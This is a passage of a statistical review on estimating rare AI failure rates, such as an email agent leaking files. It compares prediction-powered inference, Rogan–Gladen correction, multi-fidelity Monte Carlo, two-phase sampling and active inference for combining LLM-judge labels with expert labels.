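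Chen and colleagues proved the same ordering for large samples and tested it on real preferences. They took three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and another model, treated a random 10% of the human labels as known, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals from tuned PPI averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width. With β = 1 they averaged 0.35 to 0.44, and with Rogan–Gladen 0.76 to 0.96, most of the range from 0 to 1. Using the judge's labels without correction gave narrow intervals, but in some settings none of them contained the true value.

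Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI. It requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in the expert-labeled transcripts as in the population of interest, while PPI needs those transcripts to be a random sample from that population. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set in which half of the answers were correct, and varied the share of correct answers in the labeled set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen's estimates stayed unbiased, but PPI's became biased.

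For rare failures, an evaluator could therefore measure the judge's sensitivity on leaks collected elsewhere, such as by a red team, instead of waiting for leaks to turn up in random transcripts. The assumption may well be wrong, though, because red-teamers produce unusual leaks, which a judge might find easier or harder to recognise than accidental ones. Collected leaks also don't help estimate the false positive rate, which is what nearly all of the 202,000 labels in the table are for.

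An evaluator who only wants to show that the failure rate is below a limit can use the same relation. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) leaves the judge's flag rate uncorrected and instead converts a limit of α on the failure rate into a limit of f + (s − f)α on the flag rate. With the noisy judge and α = 0.001, the flag rate has to be below 0.01089, whereas a model that never failed would have a flag rate of 0.01. The evaluator has to tell these two rates apart, so they still need to know f very precisely.

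### Fitting the failure rate and the judge together

Maximum likelihood finds the values of p, s and f that make the observed labels most probable. It uses the counts of the four combinations of expert and judge labels, along with the number of flags in the large set. According to Chen and colleagues, with yes-or-no labels this is as precise as tuned PPI in large samples, so it offers no improvement by itself.

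Shen and colleagues' constrained version limits the judge's error rates by searching only within a plausible range for s and another for f. Each range is a 75% credible interval calculated from the expert-labeled transcripts. It has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the labels and a starting assumption that all values are equally likely. The limits rule out implausible combinations of s and f that happen to fit a small sample. If a range excludes the true value, the estimate becomes biased, and more data doesn't remove the bias.

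They tested the method on an automatic classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe replies from the chatbot Alpaca-7B. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of tuned PPI. Splitting the transcripts by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately raised the improvement to about 23% on the comments and over 30% on the unsafe replies. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

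These gains seem unlikely to carry over to a failure rate of one in a thousand. The classifier ran on a model with half a billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B is an early chatbot, so both probably fail far more often than that. Shen and colleagues' analysis also shows that the bias from an error in the sensitivity s is p/(1 − p) times the bias from an equal error in the false positive rate f. At the email agent's failure rate of one in a thousand, an error in f therefore biases the estimate 999 times as much as an equal error in s.

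The shortage of failures also limits this method. Suppose experts label 500 transcripts and find no leaks, and the judge wrongly flags five of the transcripts. The central 75% range for the judge's sensitivity is then 0.125 to 0.875, which comes entirely from the flat starting assumption and excludes the true value of 0.9. The range for the false positive rate is about 0.007 to 0.018. Even if the evaluator knew the sensitivity exactly, this second range would allow failure rates from zero to about 0.005.

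### A judge that flagged nothing

Every correction so far assumes that the judge flags something. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a working agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The company's automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations, such as problems with the cart's contents or the order confirmation step.

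When q is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives −f/(s − f), which is zero or negative. Multiplying q by a factor to account for missed defects still gives zero. Tuned PPI gives a valid estimate even if G is always 0, because the bracket in the control-variate formula is then zero and the estimate is the average of the expert's labels, though the evaluator gains nothing from the judge.

The judge had detected the defects. Zhang and colleagues examined 220 conversations and found that it had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart. But the scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, and 113 of the 114 were filed under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check also didn't use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule.

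An evaluator in this position should look for a better cheap signal before a better formula. The judge's notes could replace its final verdict as G. They appear in 57% of the conversations, so many may be false alarms, but a set of paired labels would show how well they track real defects.

The generator favoured long, difficult orders, so the judge may be more accurate on conversations with ordinary customers. The human labels weren't perfect either. When two people separately labeled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. Their labels would lead to estimates of 19% and 11%, and we couldn't tell which was closer to the truth using any of the corrections in this section.

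### Reusing labels from another model

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer who releases a new version every few weeks will want to reuse old labels. Rogan–Gladen appears to allow this, because s and f describe the judge, not the model being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the idea by comparing the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions.

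On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge and one shared set of labels, Rogan–Gladen estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49 points). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its Youden's J (s − f), a standard measure of a test's quality, was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Fiedler shows that sharing labels introduces a bias proportional to 1/J, so a small mismatch becomes a large error when the judge is weak. PPI doesn't avoid this problem, because the only weight that keeps it unbiased with shared labels is 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

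Using labels from each model gave better results. Tuned PPI correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 15 points was too high, and its interval just missed the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and treating a clear difference as a warning against sharing labels. Finding no clear difference is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but shared labels still put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

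J can be even more misleading when failures are rare. The noisy judge's J is 0.89, which looks excellent. Suppose a new version of the email agent leaks just as often but writes in a slightly different style, and the judge's false positive rate rises from 0.010 to 0.011. J barely changes, but Rogan–Gladen with the old labels gives a failure rate of 0.0021, more than double the true one, and the developer would conclude that the new version leaks twice as often. Each version therefore needs new expert labels, most of which will go to harmless transcripts.

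### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the expert labels a uniform random sample of transcripts and both the judge's and the expert's labels are yes-or-no, no unbiased estimator that uses only the labels has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. They also prove that if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many transcripts it grades.

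In a safety evaluation, the model is "right" when it behaves harmlessly, so the condition means that the judge mislabels at least as many transcripts as the model fails on. When failures are rare, the limit follows from counting the judge's mistakes. These are missed failures, a share p(1 − s) of all transcripts, and false flags, a share of about f. If they add up to at least p, then f is at least ps, so there are at least as many false flags as true ones. The judge's precision is then at most one half, and so is ρ², which is roughly sensitivity times precision.

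The limit applies to the noisy judge, which mislabels 1% of transcripts while the agent fails on 0.1%. This judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by 7%, far less than the limit allows. The precise judge mislabels only 0.02% of transcripts, so the limit doesn't apply, and the reduction is 81%. Dorner and colleagues also extend the result to better judges. If a judge's error rate is at least ε times the model's, then adding the judge is at most as useful as having 2/ε times as many expert labels. For the precise judge ε is 0.2, so the maximum is ten times as many labels, and the actual gain is equivalent to about five times as many.

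This makes the limit harder to beat as models become safer. If a model fails once in ten thousand uses, its judge must be wrong on fewer than one in ten thousand transcripts to save more than half of the labels. A judge could still be that accurate, because recognising a leaked file may be much easier than never leaking one. Dorner and colleagues exempt tasks where judging is substantially easier than performing.

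In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Judges that gave a probability instead of a yes or no did somewhat better, and for one of them the factor was slightly above two when it judged a model a little weaker than itself. A similar limit holds for judges that give probabilities when the evaluator uses PPI.

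The proof covers only unbiased estimators, so constrained maximum likelihood, which accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance, might exceed the limit. The proof also treats all transcripts alike, although a judge may be much more reliable on some kinds than on others. Dorner and colleagues checked this by dividing the multiple-choice questions into their 57 subjects. The factor exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama-3.1-405B judged GPT-4. It didn't exceed two in any subject when GPT-4 judged either of those stronger models.

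However, they divided the questions by subject, not by the judge's verdict. We can also conclude little from the limit about an expert who reads flagged transcripts at a much higher rate than unflagged ones, such as the one who read only the email agent's 1,600 flagged transcripts and found about 14 of its 16 leaks.

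## Dividing a budget between fidelity levels

The savings in the previous section rest on the assumption that the judge can label unlimited transcripts for free. But cheap evaluations cost something too, and an evaluator may have several to choose from. For example, the email agent could be given the same request as a static probe, in a simulated mailbox, and in a realistic sandbox with a human tester. Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo (MFMC), a control-variate estimator for several fidelity levels, includes a formula for how many evaluations to run at each level.

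### The estimator and its allocation rule

Number the levels from 0 for the trusted standard down to L for the cheapest. F is the result at level 0, Gᵢ the result at level i, and nᵢ the number of runs at level i. The runs are nested, so every scenario tested at one level also goes through all the cheaper ones. Chaudhuri and Willcox write the estimate as

average of F over n₀ + Σ βᵢ × (average of Gᵢ over all nᵢ − average of Gᵢ over the first nᵢ₋₁),

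where the sum covers levels 1 to L. Each bracket compares a cheap level's average on its full set of scenarios with its average on the smaller set that the level above also tested. With one cheap level this is the same estimator as for paired runs, and it is unbiased for the same reason.

The best weight βᵢ is Cov(F, Gᵢ)/Var(Gᵢ). Let ρᵢ be the correlation between level i and the standard, with ρ₀ = 1 and ρ = 0 for the level after the last. The variance with the best weights is

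Var(F) × Σ (ρᵢ² − ρᵢ₊₁²)/nᵢ,

with the sum now starting at level 0. For two levels, the terms are (1 − ρ²)/n₀ and ρ²/n₁. Only expensive runs can average out the part of the result that the cheap level fails to predict, while cheap runs can average out the rest.

If a run at level i costs cᵢ, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest when

nᵢ is proportional to √[(ρᵢ² − ρᵢ₊₁²)/cᵢ].

Rex and Qian (2026), in *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators*, give an equivalent formula. Dividing the resulting variance by the variance from spending the whole budget on expensive runs gives

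[Σ √((cᵢ/c₀)(ρᵢ² − ρᵢ₊₁²))]².

At this optimum, each level's share of the spending equals its share of the remaining variance, so evaluators can easily check the split in a study they have already run. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends this check for trusted labels, and advises buying more of them if their share of the variance exceeds their share of the spending. The study used fewer trusted labels than this rule recommends, giving up some precision to save money. With trusted labels for 5% of the data, it ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything.

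### When a level is worth keeping

The allocation rule works only if each cheaper level gets more runs than the level above it. So the squared correlations must fall along with the costs, and each cheap level must satisfy

cᵢ₋₁/cᵢ > (ρᵢ₋₁² − ρᵢ²)/(ρᵢ² − ρᵢ₊₁²).

A level that meets these conditions can still waste money. If a cheap run costs a hundredth of an expensive one, the inequality requires a ρ² of only about 0.01. But the variance ratio falls below 1 only when ρ² exceeds 4w/(1 + w)², where w is the cheap cost divided by the expensive cost, and here that threshold is about 0.04. Between 0.01 and 0.04, the formula gives an allocation that looks sensible but is worse than ignoring the cheap level. Single runs in two environments gave a ρ² of 0.01 when risky scenarios failed a tenth of the time, so the mock mailbox would not be worth using at this price. The safest procedure is to calculate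 the variance ratio for every combination of levels and use the combination with the lowest ratio.

The correlations in these formulas are between yes-or-no failure results, not between underlying scores. Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that what matters is how consistently two levels classify the same input as safe or failed. A probe that ranks requests well by overall riskiness could still misidentify which ones end in a leak in the sandbox.

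### Two levels at a cost ratio of 100:1

Suppose an expert label costs 100 times as much as a judge label. With the precise judge (ρ² = 0.81), the variance ratio is

(√0.19 + √(0.01 × 0.81))² = (0.436 + 0.090)² = 0.28.

The best split is about 21 judge labels per expert label, which still spends 83% of the budget on experts. It gives 28% of the variance that the same budget would give if spent only on experts. For a failure rate of 0.001, reaching a relative standard error of 0.25 takes about 3,700 expert labels and 76,000 judge labels, compared with 16,000 expert labels alone.

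With the noisy judge (ρ² = 0.07), the ratio is (√0.93 + √(0.01 × 0.07))² = 0.98, so the evaluator saves 2% of the budget. The evaluator needs 15,300 expert labels and 42,000 judge labels.

A cheaper judge hardly changes this. At a cost ratio of 1,000:1, the variance falls to 22% with the precise judge and 95% with the noisy one. If the judge's labels cost nothing, it falls to 19% and 93%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows the same limit in terms of how many human ratings a study needs. To match the precision of 200 human ratings when ρ² is 0.7, a study needs at most 100 human ratings if it also has 400 LLM ratings, and 65 if it has 2,000. It can't go below 60, however many LLM ratings it adds.

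The split doesn't have to be exact. Buying half or twice the ideal number of judge labels per expert label, for the same total budget, raises the precise judge's variance ratio only from 28% to 30%. This tolerance is useful because the ideal split depends on ρ², which is hard to measure when failures are rare.

Luo and colleagues leave to future work whether to repeat low-fidelity runs in a simulated environment on each scenario, but the formula gives an answer for a simple case. Suppose the model fails half the time on risky scenarios at both fidelity levels, the overall failure rate is 0.001, and a high-fidelity run uses 100 times as much of the budget as a low-fidelity run. With one low-fidelity run per scenario, the variance is 84% of what the same budget would give with high-fidelity runs alone. Averaging three runs lowers this to 80%, because the average better predicts how risky the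 scenario is. With ten runs it rises to 91%, because the increase in correlation no longer makes up for the budget spent on extra runs.

### Three levels

Suppose a sandbox test with a human tester costs $1,000, a run in the simulated mailbox $10, and a static probe 10 cents. Assume the squared correlations with the human test are 0.6 for the simulation and 0.2 for the probe. These correlations are illustrative, not measured. The table shows the best use of $1 million for each combination of levels.

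| Levels used | Human tests | Simulated runs | Probes | Variance compared with human tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tests alone | 1,000 | – | – | 100% |
| Human tests and probes | 995 | – | 49,800 | 81% |
| Human tests and simulation | 891 | 10,900 | – | 50% |
| All three | 903 | 9,030 | 63,900 | 49% |

Once the simulation is in use, 64,000 probes reduce the variance by only one percentage point, because MFMC uses them to estimate the simulation's average more cheaply, and that average was already fairly precise. Most of the remaining variance comes from the 40% of the human result's variance that the simulation can't predict. With only the human tests and the simulation, halving the price of a simulated run would lower the ratio from 50% to 47%, whereas raising the simulation's ρ² to 0.8 would lower it to 29%. Evaluators should probably spend any tooling money on making the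 simulation more faithful.

Even a ρ² of 0.6 is optimistic for single runs of a rare failure. If each scenario has the same failure probability at both levels, runs of the risky scenarios have to fail about 77% of the time to produce that value. An evaluation that is far too small also stays imprecise after its variance is halved. At a failure rate of 0.001, the relative standard error would be 1.0 with 1,000 human tests and 0.7 with all three levels, where the 903 human tests would contain about one failure.

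### Multilevel Monte Carlo and approximate control variates

Multilevel Monte Carlo starts with the cheapest level's average and adds the average difference between each pair of neighbouring levels, with every weight set to 1. It uses new scenarios for each difference. Engineers use it for simulations on finer and finer grids, where neighbouring levels nearly agree and the differences have little variance. The number of runs for each difference is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its variance to the combined cost of its two levels. Because the weights are fixed, the method can do worse than the same number of expensive runs alone when neighbouring levels disagree. Rex and Qian note that this happens if the top two levels' correlation is below half the ratio of their standard deviations (cheap over expensive). For the noisy judge that threshold is 1.64, which no correlation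 can reach, so the method does worse. MFMC avoids this by fitting its weights, but it isn't always better. *Extensions to Multifidelity Monte Carlo Methods for Simulations of Chaotic Systems* (2021) gives cases where each method outperforms the other.

Approximate control variates address a weakness that MFMC and multilevel Monte Carlo share. In *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification*, Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a fixed set of expensive runs, MFMC can't reduce variance more than a single cheap level with a perfectly known average would, however many cheap levels it uses. Their estimators compare every cheap level directly with the expensive runs, so each level can add information that the others miss. In the three-level example, MFMC can't reduce the variance per human test below 40% of its original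 value, even with unlimited cheap runs. Approximate control variates could reduce it to 31% if the probe and the simulation had a correlation of only 0.2 with each other, perhaps because they catch different kinds of leak. The gain is greatest when nobody can add more expensive runs, as with a finished red-teaming exercise. The drawback is that the evaluator must also estimate the correlations between cheap levels and usually needs numerical optimisation to divide the budget. Rex and Qian have now derived formulas for a broad class of nested estimators that reach the same limit.

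*A Multifidelity Monte Carlo Method for Realistic Computational Budgets* (2022) explains that the standard allocation can also go wrong when the budget covers only a few expensive runs. With $3,000 for the three levels above, the formula gives 2.7 human tests, and rounding down the number of tests at each level leaves about a quarter of the money unspent. Better rounding methods exist, but a study that small can't measure a rare failure rate with any of them.

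### Sending a random share to the expert

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler design in which a cheap rater labels every transcript and an expert labels each one with a fixed probability π. The estimate, which is PPI with β = 1, is the average cheap label plus the average correction. The correction is (F − G)/π for transcripts the expert labeled and zero for the rest.

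Write D for the average of (F − G)², which for yes-or-no labels is the share of transcripts that the cheap rater mislabels. The best probability is

π = √[(c₁/c₀) × D/(Var(F) − D)], provided that D < Var(F) × c₀/(c₀ + c₁).

If the condition does not hold, the best policy is to send everything to the expert and ignore the judge. When failures are rare, Var(F) is almost equal to the failure rate p, so the condition holds roughly when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model has failures. The factor-of-two limit on a judge's savings stops applying at the same threshold.

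The noisy judge fails this test. With p = 0.001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, it misses a leak in 0.0001 of all transcripts and raises a false alarm in 0.00999, so D is 0.01009. The variance of the expert's label is 0.000999, about a tenth of that. The precise judge passes, with a D of 0.0002. At a cost ratio of 100:1, the expert should read 5% of the transcripts the judge reads, and the variance falls to 29%, nearly as low as with MFMC.

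Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calibrating the cheap rater first, so that it outputs a probability instead of a verdict. The noisy judge, if perfectly calibrated, would give a flagged transcript a leak probability of about 8% and an unflagged one about 0.01%. It would then pass the test, and the expert would read 36% of the transcripts. But the saving would still be only 2%, the same as MFMC's, because calibration doesn't give the judge any new information.

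Their experiments on real data went much better, but they measured much more common outcomes. One task was to estimate how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, using 1,073 comparisons. The "expensive" label was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained to predict those verdicts. The other task used human labels of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document.

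Another version of the policy also varies π with the input. With settings learned from comparisons between other chatbots, it needed about 40% of the expert-only budget to reach a typical error of 0.05. On a subset containing only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50%. The fixed-probability policy also beat expert labels alone in every experiment, and on the full Chatbot Arena data it did nearly as well as the input-dependent one. Error fell by less when the researchers had to learn the settings from 200 fully labeled examples of the task itself.

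An error of 0.05 is reasonable for a win rate, but it is 50 times the email agent's failure rate of 0.001. The settings would also be harder to learn, because a sample of 200 transcripts contains no leak 82% of the time. When that happens, the estimated variance of the expert's label is zero and the policy sends every transcript to the expert.

### Robots in simulation and on hardware

The best evidence on pairing two environments comes from robotics, where a simulator can replay each physical trial. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that moves toy kitchen items onto a plate or into a box. Their method, SureSim, applies PPI to 60 paired trials plus hundreds or thousands of extra simulations. To limit the effect of randomness, they used the same random seeds in both settings and, for each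 physical trial, averaged 20 simulations with slightly different starting positions.

For a control program trained on one task, real and simulated scores correlated at about 0.7, and SureSim saved more than 25% of the hardware trials. For a general-purpose robot model called π₀ (unrelated to the probability π), the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. Based on variance alone, the saving for the first program should have been nearly half. The difference probably comes from SureSim's confidence intervals, which are wider because they remain valid with small samples.

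The outcomes in these tests were common, with average real scores of 0.25 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). Badithela and colleagues also tested π₀ without its most difficult starting position, which raised its average score to 0.98. The correlation dropped to −0.05, and the simulations saved nothing. The difference between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores, so the simulator failed for the same reason as the noisy judge. This test is the closest of the three to a rare-failure problem, but the robot still fell short far more often than the email agent leaks.

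Luo and colleagues found an even wider range of results. For real cars on curves and at intersections, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives reduced the variance by 70% to 83% for distance to the nearest other vehicle and deviation from the centre of the lane, with correlations above 0.9. For a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. Adding a trained prediction function raised the reduction to about 6%.

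These measures give a useful number on every trial, whereas a yes-or-no record of rare crashes would be almost entirely zeros. The results show that pairing with a good simulator can greatly reduce the high-fidelity testing needed to estimate everyday performance, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Luo and colleagues state that measuring the tails is critical for safety but not the focus of their work.

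### Language models with several levels

No published study appears to apply MFMC across static probes, sandboxes and human tests of a language model. The closest work, *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), combines several cheap automatic raters with different prices. Its method learns the raters' costs and correlations and chooses which combinations to buy, depending on the budget. In three language-model evaluation settings, it had consistently lower error than existing methods.

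The best combination can change with the budget. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) compares a cheap and an expensive predictor over a range of budgets. At the smallest budgets, methods that relied on the expensive predictor couldn't run. Mixing the predictors was best at every budget in one task, estimating the share of adults above an income threshold. In another task, the method used almost only the cheap predictor at every budget. A small pilot may therefore not show whether probes would be useful in a large study.

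Extending this from raters to environments would require measuring how often the same scenarios lead to failure in a probe, a simulation and a human-led test of the same model. Nobody seems to have published this measurement, so we can't say whether squared correlations like 0.6 and 0.2 are realistic. The example above suggests that these correlations matter far more than the prices.

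## Sending expensive tests where failures are likely

The noisy LLM judge saves almost nothing as a control variate, because only one in twelve of its flags is correct. But the transcripts it flags, about 1% of the total, contain 90% of the email agent's leaks. An evaluator can therefore have the expert read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling.

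### How two-phase sampling works

1. The judge labels a large random sample of transcripts.
2. The evaluator sorts them into strata, such as flagged and unflagged.
3. The expert reads a random sample from each stratum, at a rate that can differ between strata.
4. The evaluator multiplies the failure rate found in each stratum by that stratum's share of all transcripts, and adds the results.

The variance of the estimate is the sum of W²σ²/n over the strata, where W is a stratum's share of all transcripts, n is the number the expert reads from it, and σ is the standard deviation of the expert's labels within it. For a fixed total number of expert labels, the variance is lowest when each n is proportional to Wσ. This rule, called Neyman allocation, has the expert read more transcripts from strata that are large or whose outcomes are hard to predict. The variance is then (ΣWσ)² divided by the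 total number of expert labels.

The following calculation is for the version of the email agent that leaks once in 1,000 tasks and the judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transcripts (W) | 0.01089 | 0.98911 |
| Failure rate | 0.083 | 0.0001 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.275 | 0.010 |
| W × σ | 0.0030 | 0.0099 |
| Share of expert labels | 23% | 77% |

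With n labels, the variance of the estimate is 0.000168/n, about a sixth of the 0.000999/n from reading transcripts at random. To reach a relative standard error of 0.25, the expert reads about 2,700 transcripts instead of 16,000.

Of those 2,700 transcripts, about 620 are flagged and contain about 51 leaks. The other 2,060 or so contain an average of 0.2 leaks, so 81% of the time the expert finds none among them and the estimate is about 0.0009. Each leak the expert does find there adds about 0.0005 to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but it is usually a little low and occasionally much too high, so a confidence interval must be calculated from the counts, not from the usual standard error.

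Every stratum that could contain a failure needs a positive chance of being sampled. That includes the unflagged transcripts, even though reading them rarely turns up a leak. If the expert skipped them, the estimate would be 0.0009 however many flagged transcripts the expert read, and the data wouldn't show whether the judge misses a tenth of the leaks or nine tenths. The expert also needs to read enough unflagged transcripts. In this example, if they get less than a tenth of the expert's reading, the variance is higher than with random reading.

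### Missed failures matter more than false alarms

With a yes-or-no judge and Neyman allocation, the variance relative to random reading simplifies to

[√(sf) + √((1 − s)(1 − f))]²,

where s is the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. For the noisy judge, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.31. The larger one comes almost entirely from the leaks that the judge misses. If the judge missed nothing, the variance would be a hundredth of that for random reading, even with the same false positive rate.

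The table gives the number of expert labels needed for a relative standard error of 0.25 when the failure rate is 0.001 and the judge's labels are free and unlimited.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPI with the best weight | Two-phase sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 14,800 | 2,700 |
| 0.90 | 0.0001 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 14,600 | 630 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1,600 | 190 |

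Raising the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the sixfold reduction from two-phase sampling to about 25-fold, but hardly helps PPI. Lowering the false positive rate helps PPI but hardly helps two-phase sampling. In PPI, the expert reads flagged transcripts only as often as they occur, and false flags outweigh the real ones in the correction. In two-phase sampling, the expert reads a flagged transcript once and the evaluator then knows whether the flag was false. A missed leak is a bigger problem because it is among the 99% of transcripts of which the expert reads only a small fraction.

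All of the extra gain comes from the expert reading the two strata at different rates. If the expert read both at the same rate, the stratified estimate would have the same variance as PPI with the best weight.

The formula above doesn't include the failure rate, so two-phase sampling still reduces the variance sixfold if the developer makes the agent ten times safer and the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI's saving, by contrast, drops from 7% to under 1%. The expert does have to provide ten times as many labels, about 27,000, because failures are rarer.

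The 25-fold figure calls for some caution because only about 316 of the 630 labels go to unflagged transcripts. If the judge missed half of the leaks, all 316 would still be harmless about 85% of the time, and the evaluator would unknowingly report half the true rate. An evaluator should rely on a design this small only with separate evidence about the judge's sensitivity.

These figures also ignore the cost of the judge's labels and the chance variation in the first sample. Suppose an expert label costs 100 times as much as a judge label. In the best plan, the judge labels about 47,000 transcripts, and the expert reads all of the roughly 520 it flags and one in 21 of the rest. This costs as much as about 3,300 expert labels, nearly a fivefold saving over random reading, whereas MFMC with the same judge saved 2%. But the agent has to produce 47,000 transcripts, compared with 16,000 for random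 reading. If producing a transcript costs as much as having the expert read it, even the best plan for those prices saves only about a fifth.

### Strata based on a judge's scores

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, so the evaluator can group examples into bands by score. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply PPI separately within each band. Each band has its own weight for the judge's scores, so the scores can count heavily where the judge is accurate and very little elsewhere. They prove that in large samples, with every band sampled in proportion to its size, this method is never worse than ordinary PPI.

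They tested the method with ten bands on 2,727 machine-written summaries, on answers that a system had to support with a document, and on galaxy images. Compared with using human labels alone, ordinary tuned PPI narrowed the confidence intervals by about 10%, 20% and 25% respectively, and stratifying narrowed them by 20%, 30% and 35% in the best cases. On the summaries, 300 human ratings with the judge gave about the same precision as 600 without it. But the guarantees hold only for large samples, and the outcomes in these tests were far more common than the email agent's leaks.

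Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much each part of such a method contributes. On three sets of human preferences, sampling from ten bands of the judge's scores in proportion to their size and averaging the human labels reduced the squared error by 7% to 38%. This stratification captured most of the benefit of the scores, so adding even the best possible linear correction based on them removed only another 1% to 5% of the error, both on these preferences and on 19 question-answering systems.

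Unequal allocation had a much larger effect, but it sometimes made the estimates worse. To set the allocation, Liu and colleagues used the judge's scores to predict how variable the human labels would be in each band. Across the 19 systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, the human labels in the five lowest bands were all the same, so moving labels out of those bands lost nothing. In the worst case, the judge scored every answer in the top band as almost certainly supported by its document, but people agreed for only 77% of them. The rule cut that band from 25 labels to five, although its labels were among those most needed.

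Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20. This is a good reason to allocate labels as if the judge were somewhat less reliable than it appears.

A pilot study can replace the judge's estimate of its own reliability in deciding where to send expensive tests. When Liu and colleagues used pilot labels to adjust the allocation moderately, the error fell for 17 of the 19 systems but in only one of eight comparisons on preferences. With this adjustment, the usual 95% intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

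When failures are rare, a pilot can't estimate the noisy judge's sensitivity, because the expert would have to read about 10,000 unflagged transcripts to find one leak that the judge missed. The evaluator has to assume a value, but a moderate error does little harm. If the evaluator plans for a sensitivity of 0.99 and the true value is 0.90, half of the reading goes to unflagged transcripts instead of 77%, and the variance still falls 4.6-fold.

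### Letting the judge's uncertainty set the odds

Active inference drops the strata and gives every transcript its own probability of expert review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start from the same estimate as the design that sends a random share to the expert, but divide each correction (F − G) by that transcript's own probability, π(X). With N transcripts judged, the variance of the estimate is

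(1/N) × (Var(F) + E[(F − G)² × (1/π(X) − 1)]).

This is lowest when π(X) is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, E[(F − G)² | X]. The expert then mostly reads transcripts that the judge is likely to get wrong. On survey, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès sometimes used over 80% fewer labels than methods without machine predictions needed.

Nobody knows the judge's expected error on a transcript, so we have to use the judge's stated uncertainty instead. Suppose the judge has labeled 100,000 transcripts, and it labeled one of them harmless with so little uncertainty that the transcript's probability of expert review is one in 10,000. If this transcript contains a leak, the expert will almost certainly never see it. But if the expert does read it, the correction is 10,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.1, and the estimated failure rate jumps to about a hundred times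 the true one. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because a very rare, large overestimate balances many slight underestimates.

Zrnic and Candès mix the active rule with uniform sampling so that no transcript's probability of review gets close to zero. For rare failures, the mixing matters even when the judge's probabilities are perfectly accurate. With yes-or-no labels, their practical rule makes the probability of review proportional to the smaller of the judge's two class probabilities, without a square root. For the noisy judge, that is the probability of a leak, about 8% for flagged transcripts and 0.01% for the others. Flagged transcripts then get nine tenths of the reviews, and the variance is no lower than with uniform sampling. An equal mix of this rule and uniform sampling, which they use by default when transcripts arrive one at a time, reduces the variance about fivefold.

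Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to choose the mixture of the active rule and uniform sampling. They estimate the judge's errors from an initial batch of labels and allow for mistakes in that estimate. They recommend a "geometric" path between the two rules, which multiplies powers of them together instead of averaging them. Halfway along this path, a probability of review proportional to the chance of a leak becomes proportional to the square root of that chance, which is the best rule for the noisy judge.

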